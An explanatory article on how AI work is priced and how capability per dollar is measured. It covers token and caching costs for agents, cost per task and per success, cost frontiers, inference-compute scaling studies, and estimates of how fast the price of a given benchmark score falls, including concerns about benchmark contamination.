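# Capability per dollar of AI systems and how much work one person can automate

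## How AI work is produced and paid for

Capability per dollar is the amount of work an AI system can do for a given sum of money. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their systems to both the public and firms. Some of these systems can complete long tasks, such as writing a program or building a valuation in a spreadsheet, with little supervision. How much of this work one person can automate depends on what the systems can do, what each run costs, and how much time the person must still spend on the result.

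### Models and tokens

The product being sold is the language model, usually called a "model", which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This ability lets it answer questions, continue documents and write computer code. Many models now take images as well as text.

A model works in tokens, small pieces of text that are often parts of words. Software converts the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software converts those back into text. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens (roughly four characters per token) and a research paper PDF is about 125,000.

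Sellers charge separately for input tokens, which are everything the model receives, and output tokens, which are everything it produces. An output token usually costs several times as much as an input token, partly because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to produce output one token at a time. Many models also produce reasoning tokens as they work towards an answer. The user may see only a summary of this reasoning but pays the output price for all of it. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five reasoning effort settings for that model, from "low" to "max". A higher setting doesn't change the price per token, but it tends to increase the number of tokens.

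Tokens are an awkward unit for pricing AI work, partly because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic warned buyers that its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may use up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, so a bill could rise by about a third even if the price per token stayed the same. Tokens from different models also differ widely in value. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026 and found input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

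Researchers compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 49.1% for the company's newest general model and 32.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Both scores come from a very high effort setting, while the 41.1% that Anthropic lists for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from a medium one. A benchmark score therefore describes a model at a particular effort setting and cost.

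### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model only turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The software that runs the loop and operates the tools is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness.

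*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The harness, the software that runs the loop, first assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the current permissions, the working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a command that displays the existing document. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

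A model's context is everything it receives at a given step. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens the input and output of one call can total. GPT-6 Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens.

### Three ways to buy it

An individual can get AI work in three ways. The first is to pay the list price per token through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program such as a harness call the model directly. The second is a monthly subscription, which charges a flat fee for a limited amount of use, usually through the company's own apps. Some models are sold both ways. For example, Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to subscribers on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans and to developers by the token. The third way is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download and run. The user then pays for hardware, owned or rented,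 instead of tokens.

List prices are the most useful of these for explaining cost, because they show what each part of a run adds to the bill.

### Why an agent costs more than a chat

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend any earlier material the model needs, and the seller charges for it again. Chat works the same way, but a short chat has little history to resend. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs less than two cents.

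Take an agent at the same prices that needs 50 steps to finish a task. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens, which is not extravagant: the descriptions of Anthropic's browser tools alone take up about 6,600. Each step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents, command results and the model's own output, and at each step the model produces 500 tokens. The first step sends 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000, and the fiftieth 108,000. In general, a run of *n* steps that starts with *c* tokens and grows by *g* a step sends

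*n* × *c* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens in total, which here is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,950,000. Only 108,000 of those tokens are new when the harness sends them. The other 2,842,000 are repeats.

| Part of the run | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Repeated input | 2,842,000 | $14.21 | $1.42 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.63 | $0.63 |
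| Total | 2,975,000 | $15.38 | $2.59 |

Without any discount, the run costs about $15.40, nearly 900 times as much as the chat question, and more than nine-tenths of that pays for text the model has already processed. The second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run that takes 100 steps instead of 50 costs about $55.75, or 3.6 times as much.

The last column of the table shows the effect of prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, the seller's computers can store the intermediate results and reuse them if the next prompt begins with the same tokens. The seller then charges less for the repeated part. If that part is billed at a tenth of the normal input price, the 50-step run costs about $2.60. These prices are illustrative, and the total leaves out what some sellers charge for writing to the cache. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 times the input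 price for this, which would add about 14 cents.

Bolin explains that with caching, computation grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. The price falls by less, because sellers still charge for every cached token at every step. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the usual price, the 100-step run costs about $7.64, still three times as much as the 50-step run.

Input makes up most of the cost in both columns. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found the same for real agents doing programming tasks, even with caching on. These agents also used orders of magnitude more tokens than chat. Output can cost more than input when the model reasons heavily. If the model in the example produced 2,500 tokens a step instead of 500, and the context grew no faster, the cached run would cost about $5.10, with output accounting for three-fifths of that.

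The discount is also easy to lose. A cache works only while the new prompt matches the old one exactly from the first token, so a good harness adds material at the end and leaves the beginning unchanged. According to Bolin, switching models or changing the set of tools partway through a Codex session breaks the match, as did an early bug that listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Caches also expire. Anthropic's cheaper option lasts five minutes and its more expensive one lasts an hour. If the cache expires while the agent in the example waits for its user's approval before the fiftieth step, the input for that step costs 54 cents instead of about six.

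A harness can also shorten the context. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step Bolin calls compaction. This is mainly meant to keep the agent from running out of context window, but it also saves money. Cutting the example's context back to 15,000 tokens after step 25 would reduce the total input from 2.95 million tokens to about 1.8 million, not counting the tokens used to make the summary. However, the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

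### Current list prices

In early December 2026, the leading companies' prices range from below the illustrative ones to above them. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for three models, taken from Anthropic's price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last column gives the cost of the 50-step run at each model's prices. It includes the $10 per million tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for short-term cache writes on these models; Google lists no such charge for Gemini 4 Argon.

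| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 50-step run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $2.65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $3.22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.50 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same headline prices, yet the run costs about a fifth more on Astra, only because its cached input is priced higher. For anyone running agents, the price of cached input can matter more than the headline prices. It has also been changing quickly. OpenAI has lowered it from the $1.00 it charged on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon's prices all doubled when a promotion ended on 30 November. During the promotion, the same run would have cost 75 cents.

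Other charges and discounts apply on top of these rates. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the price of the tokens that the results add to the context. Anthropic doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for faster service and halves it for batches of requests that can wait, though the batch discount does not apply to the agents it hosts. Some prices also depend on the length of the prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer prompts, and cached tokens count towards the limit. The example agent would exceed the limit at step 47 and pay five times the rate for its last four steps.

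An agent's running time is a poor predictor of its cost. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of programming with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, including $0.08 for hosting the session. That figure assumes 50,000 input tokens for the whole hour, but the agent in the 50-step example exceeds that total at its fourth step.

The last column of the table also assumes that every model needs the same 50 steps and the same number of tokens, but in practice these differ. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark of long professional projects, while scoring 6.2 percentage points higher. The saving from using fewer tokens is in addition to a 20% cut in input and output prices, and it does not appear in price lists. A model with lower prices can also cost more per task if it needs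 more steps. At half the illustrative prices, a model that needed 100 steps would cost about $3.80 with caching, compared with $2.60 for a model at the full prices that finished in 50.

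## What "capability per dollar" measures

Researchers, sellers and reviewers combine capability and cost in several ways, and the methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders. For example, suppose a hypothetical model A costs $1 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens on a task and succeeds half the time, while a hypothetical model B costs $5 per million tokens, uses 30,000 tokens on the same task and succeeds 90% of the time.

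| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) divided by token price ($) | 50 | 18 |
| Cost per task (one attempt) | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Cost per success | $0.20 | $0.17 |

Model B costs less per completed task than model A, even though model A costs a third less per attempt and its score divided by its token price is almost three times as high.

### Score divided by token price

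A benchmark score divided by a token price is easy to calculate, but it ignores how many tokens each model uses. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list prices for input and output tokens. *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, a Polish news report from Tabletowo, gives OpenAI's launch figures for both models on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research work on a computer. Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% at $45.21 per task, and Astra scored 77.1% at $7.15. Dividing score by token price puts the two models within about 5% of each other, but Fable 5.2 cost about six times as much per task on this test.

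*The Price of Thinking* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who found that the model with the lower list price actually cost more to use in about one in three of 336 comparisons. On single questions, this happened because models differed in how much reasoning they did. For agents, the number of steps and the growing context also mattered.

It isn't clear which token price to use when calculating capability per dollar. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down a programming agent's costs at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. At low effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the spending.

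Benchmark scores also have no natural unit. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages nine benchmarks, giving office work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. Other weights would be just as defensible. One benchmark, a test of office projects, produces an Elo rating. Elo ratings, which come from chess, are based on head-to-head results, so only the difference between two ratings has meaning. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 before including it in the average.

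That conversion can decide which model looks like better value. Suppose a strong model has a rating of 1,800, a weak one has a rating of 1,000, and the strong one costs twice as much. The company's formula turns the ratings into scores of 0.65 and 0.25, so the strong model has 2.6 times the score for twice the money and looks like better value. If the company had divided the ratings by 2,500 instead, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.40. The strong model would then have only 1.8 times the score, and the weak one would look like better value.

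Even with a better scale, the ratio would be flawed, because points don't add up across answers. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. That is about 36 points per dollar at low effort and 6 at maximum. But if a problem is too hard for the model at low effort, ten low-effort attempts will produce ten wrong answers. The ratio favours whatever is cheapest, so a program that guessed at random for almost nothing could rank first.

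### Cost per task

Cost per task measures the cost of an attempt rather than the price of a token. Artificial Analysis adds up the charges for input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers on each benchmark, divides by the number of tasks, and averages the results using the index's weights. The table shows some of its figures from October and November 2026, including one from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The cost for GPT-6.2 Sol is an estimate based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

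| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum (November) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum (October) | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum (October) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum (October) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low (October) | 35 | $0.98 |

These figures depend heavily on the tasks. In September, on an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gave costs of $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. The new tasks nearly doubled both costs. The cost ratio between two models can also change with the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models tied on both a general index and a coding index, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1 on the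 general index and about 60% as much on the coding index.

Effort settings can also distort cost comparisons. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said the model beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable 5.2 at maximum. Opus 5.5 costs a tenth as much at low effort as at maximum, so a comparison with a rival's most expensive setting can exaggerate the gap between the models. At a lower setting, Fable 5.2 might have come much closer to Astra's cost.

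Cost per task also counts a failed attempt the same as a successful one. A model that gives up after two steps looks cheap.

### Cost per success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that takes failure into account. If one attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, then

cost per success = *C* / *R*

The formula follows from the expected number of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results, a buyer needs an average of 1/*R* attempts to get one success. On average, Model A needs two attempts at 10 cents each, or 20 cents, and Model B needs about 1.1 attempts at 15 cents each, or just under 17 cents. Model A would have to succeed 60% of the time to match Model B's cost. When *R* is zero, the cost is infinite because the model never gives a correct answer.

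Erol and colleagues also include a human expert among the options, assumed to be nearly always right and paid by the hour, so the lowest cost of solving a problem is always finite. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 this way and found that none was cheapest on every task. For two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost about 0.005 cents per correct answer, while the reasoning model o3-mini cost 23 times as much. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, o3-mini was cheaper. With the expert as a fallback, the expected cost per problem was $2.03 using o3-mini and $15.33 using Llama.

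The study also tested two common ways of spending more on each question. Majority voting asks a model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer, and self-refinement has the model revise its own work. Both methods rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

OpenAI's *a scorecard for the ai age* also judges cost by the completed task. It argues that an expensive model can be the best value even for routine requests if it gets the answer right in one pass. OpenAI sells expensive models, but the argument holds when success rates differ enough. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one programming task given as a raw bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Low effort would cost less per completed task only if each attempt cost less than about 47% as much as a high-effort attempt.

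OpenAI's launch figures show how far apart costs per attempt and per success can be on hard work. Harvey LAB-AA is a test of legal assignments in which a submission must meet every requirement, and a material factual error scores zero. From the scores and costs that Tabletowo lists, the cost per success is:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | $39.84 | $553 |
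| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | $6.35 | $42 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 11.1% | $1.92 | $17 |

The models rank in the same order here by cost per attempt and by cost per success, but the gaps between them differ. Fable 5.2 costs about six times as much as Astra per attempt and 13 times as much per success. Sol's advantage over Astra shrinks from 3.3 times per attempt to 2.4 times per success.

These calculations are rough because they divide one average by another. Suppose a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on one problem and 10% on another. Its average success rate is 50%, so dividing the averages gives 20 cents per success. But the easy problem costs about 11 cents per success and the hard one costs a dollar, for an average of about 56 cents. If the model never solves the hard problem, retrying is a waste of money. Erol and colleagues avoid the error by calculating the cost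 per success for each problem before averaging. These calculations also don't work for tests that give partial credit, such as the Agents' Last Exam measure in OpenAI's 5% claim, because a score of 73% doesn't mean that the model succeeded at 73% of the tasks.

The formula also assumes that checking whether an attempt succeeded costs nothing. That is nearly true for a program with good automatic tests, but a person has to read a legal memo to check it, and their time may cost more than running the model.

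### The cost frontier

A buyer choosing among many models cares most about the cheapest way to reach a given standard. The cost frontier is the lowest cost at which any model available on a given date reaches each level of performance. On a chart of score against cost, it connects the models and effort settings for which no alternative both scores higher and costs less. Economists call this a Pareto frontier.

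Some models never appear on the cost frontier. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes in July 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort setting of Terra, the middle size, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. By mid-November, only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were on the index's cost frontier.

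Moving up the frontier can also raise the cost sharply. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, described a chart from an older version of the index on which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at about 2.8 cents per task. The models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3, at least 14 times as much. In October, moving from GPT-6.1 Sol's 55 points to Opus 5.5's 58 multiplied the cost by eight. Whether three points are worth $8.77 per task depends on the work.

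Measuring a frontier well takes a lot of testing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a frontier measured by Emberson and Roodman, of the research group Epoch AI, across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. That frontier included 87 models between April 2025 and July 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* had its own cost-per-task data for only 14 of them, and those data were too noisy to show whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had risen or fallen.

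A frontier also shows the cost for a buyer who always picks the right model. In October's index, six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks, so the frontier for legal work may differ from the one for physics. Someone who has paid for access to a single company's models may be paying well above the lowest cost without knowing it.

### How scores rise with spending

A model can do more at the same effort setting if it is allowed to keep working. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much more. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

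The main experiment tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to 12 models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The token limit per attempt was 5 to 30 million on the five main benchmarks, and 50 and 100 million on the two cybersecurity ones. For most of the tests, this was roughly 10 to 600 times the usual default.

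To make use of these budgets, the software summarised earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, but a run ended early if the model kept submitting the same one. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, which the study calls oracle feedback, it received confirmation of whether each answer was correct and stopped once it had solved the task.

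The table shows the average gain in percentage points from raising the usual budget to the new limit. Where the usual budget is a range, the comparison starts from its upper end. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, calculated from the study's figures.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | New limit | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
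| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only a little, partly because the benchmark's usual budget was already generous. Relative to the size of the budget increase, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely changed, even with over 600 times the usual budget. Gains also varied widely between models, with reported margins of ±11.0 points on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

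McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On HealthBench, every model flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, none had flattened by 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six flattened before 5 million. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. All ten models tested on a set of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest and newest of five models flattened before 100 million tokens, probably because the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was stuck near the bottom and the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

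Newer models generally benefited more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. The researchers separated three possible causes: newer models might solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or use fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, and on three of them the gains were clearly concentrated among harder tasks. They were also more consistent on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models therefore gain more from extra spending mainly because they can solve more of the hard problems, so continued work is more likely to end in a solution.

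Feedback made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. Even the lower figure overstates what a user would get, because the study gave credit if any answer was correct, while a user would have to pick the right one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks.

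The study also offers evidence on whether many weak attempts can replace a strong one. It compared one long attempt with ten that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any one was right. Splitting the budget raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. It helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam (from 41.7% to 60.6%) and HealthBench (from 50.1% to 78.4%), where a model can answer without a long series of steps. At smaller budgets, ten attempts at the mathematics and programming tasks did worse than one because none of them got far enough. Splitting also helped newer models less.

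All of these results came from one simple harness, and a better one might change the curves. The budgets are also in tokens rather than dollars. As a rough conversion, the 50-step run in the previous section cost about 87 cents per million tokens with caching, at its illustrative prices. At that rate, the higher FrontierMath limit would raise the maximum cost of an attempt from 87 cents to about $8.70.

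### What a small budget buys

A model's capability is therefore a curve over spending, and a benchmark score is one point on it. McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between the two ends of the curve. Results at the expensive end show what a well-funded organisation could do, while results at the cheap end show what people with little money could do, including those who mean harm. Testing only at maximum effort therefore reveals little about the second group, and testing on a tight budget may miss what the first could achieve.

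In the study, newer models scored higher at large token budgets and also began to succeed at smaller ones. The choice of model can also matter more than the effort setting. For a little under a dollar per task, Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 on the Intelligence Index in October, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November. A budget of $100 pays for about a hundred attempts with Sol, or fewer than four with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, which scores eight points higher than Sol.

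## How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

The first estimates of how fast the cost frontier moves date from 2024. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could score 42 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06. In March 2025, Epoch AI measured the price decline for many scores on six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50.

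### The cost of running a whole test

Both estimates use the price per token, so they miss changes in how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for this reason. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark.

The MIT team collected archived prices from Artificial Analysis for April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. It multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, so the results include the cost of lengthy reasoning. The study covers three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). The data ranged from 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified to 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

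For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. They then fitted this equation to the rest:

log(cost of the benchmark) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × (time in years)

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The coefficient *c* is the yearly change in log cost for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond, *c* is about −1.67, so the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 (e^1.67) a year.

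| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year. The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, where the interval includes figures below 1, which would mean that costs rose. This weakness matters because fixing software is the closest of the three tasks to what an agent does.

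The measured rate of decline can depend heavily on the test. Gundlach and colleagues report that Erol and colleagues found cost per success fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. The rate also varies with the level of performance: costs fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model at any given time rose.

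Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower than Epoch AI's because they count the tokens used, start later, and include far more models. Counting tokens may not explain much of the gap. Epoch AI checked six of its own trends, and in the one with the largest difference, the price fell 400-fold a year per token and 200-fold a year per test.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The Plunging Price of Thought* (Emberson and Roodman, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴ = 0.079 of what it was, about a 13-fold fall.

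The estimate uses five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as the mock AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and a set of puzzles called Mystery Game. For each score and date, Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach that score. They simulated different token budgets, so the cheapest option could be a strong model using few tokens or a weaker one using many.

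Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond. A model from OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025, scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall. The 75% is on an adjusted scale where 0% is the score expected from guessing. Guessing gets 25% of the questions right, so the unadjusted score is 25 + 0.75 × 75 = 81.25%.

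A 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, far more than 13-fold. The difference is mostly due to how recently the performance level was first reached. When a model first reaches a new level, its cost falls 66% a quarter on average, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The GPQA example stayed close to the early rate throughout. The 13-fold figure averages over levels of different ages, so it is a poor guide to any one level. If the decline slows evenly between those two rates, a new level becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, compared with 169 times at a steady 13-fold a year.

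This pattern fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that costs fall fastest at high scores, since models have usually reached those scores only recently. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Emberson and Roodman did not test that explanation. The slowdown appears in only three of the five benchmarks.

The rate of decline also varied by type of task. Costs fell 50–52% a quarter on the mathematics benchmarks (a factor of 16 to 19 a year) and 39–43% a quarter on the games (a factor of 7 to 10 a year).

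Roodman and Bye also compare AI with other technologies, and say its price has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing. The comparison uses logarithms. According to Pplware, sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper each year from 2001 to 2025, and ln(13)/ln(1.84) is about 4.2. The comparison is loose, because sequencing is a fairly uniform product with a market price, while the AI figure is the price of reaching a test score. The record for AI is also short, and Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the pre-2023 figures come from extrapolation and outside research.

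Emberson and Roodman warn against reading their numbers as exact, because they have only three years of data and could have averaged it in several reasonable ways. They also raise the more serious problem that companies may train models specifically for well-known tests. A cheap new model that has seen a benchmark's questions, or many like them, may pass a threshold that once took a much better model. The measured price will then fall further than the price of real ability.

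There is good evidence that this happens. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human bug fix or details of the problem statement word for word. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, a commentary on the Epoch report, argues that training for tests can't explain the whole price decline. That seems right for a fall of several hundredfold, but it doesn't establish how much of the decline is real.

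### Prices across the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure the effect of suspect benchmarks as part of a study of the whole market. The study uses 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers to build a quality-adjusted price index, the kind of statistic economists use for computers, where a new machine may cost the same as the old one but do much more.

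Economists have two main ways to build such an index. A matched-model index tracks the price of each product while it is on sale. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much higher quality adds to a product's price, then calculates how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same.

A made-up example shows how much the methods' results can differ. A weak model costs $1 per million tokens and a strong one costs $10. A year later, both prices are the same, but a new model matches the strong one and costs $1.

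| Method | Result after a year |
|---|---|
| Matched-model index | No change |
| Cheapest strong model | 90% fall (tenfold) |
| Hedonic index | 48% fall |

The matched-model index shows no change because neither of the original models changed its price. The cheapest strong model went from $10 to $1.

The hedonic index falls 48%. The average log price falls by 0.384, because the market now has two models at $1 and one at $10. Average capability, counting the weak model as 1 and the strong ones as 2, rises from 1.5 to 1.667. In a regression on the five prices, each step of capability adds 1.645 to log price, so the improvement is worth 1.645 × 0.167 = 0.274. The quality-adjusted change in log price is therefore −0.384 − 0.274 = −0.658, which puts the index at e^−0.658 = 0.52 of its earlier level.

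Zhu did the same with real prices, measuring capability on a scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Prices are per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price rose by 0.07 a year, but improvement in the models was worth 0.58, so the quality-adjusted log price fell by 0.51 a year. This is a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell only 7% a year.

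The whole decline therefore came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it happened in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February drop, lowers the annual fall from 40% to 35%. From January to July 2026, the index rose about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

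Zhu then checked the ten older benchmarks that link early and recent models on the capability scale. Nine had enough data to test whether they worked differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had trained on the questions. Six of the nine worked differently. The table shows the annual fall with and without those six, using three ways of handling uncertainty about each model's capability.

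| Treatment of uncertain capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the likely range (Zhu's main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Uncertain estimates moved towards the average | 53% | 30% |
| Best estimates used as if exact | 59% | 32% |

Without the suspect benchmarks, all three methods give a fall in price of about 30% a year, though the intervals for the first two include zero. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking (correlation 0.998) or their average improvement. But it cut the estimated price of each unit of capability by about half under the second and third methods, so the same improvement was worth less.

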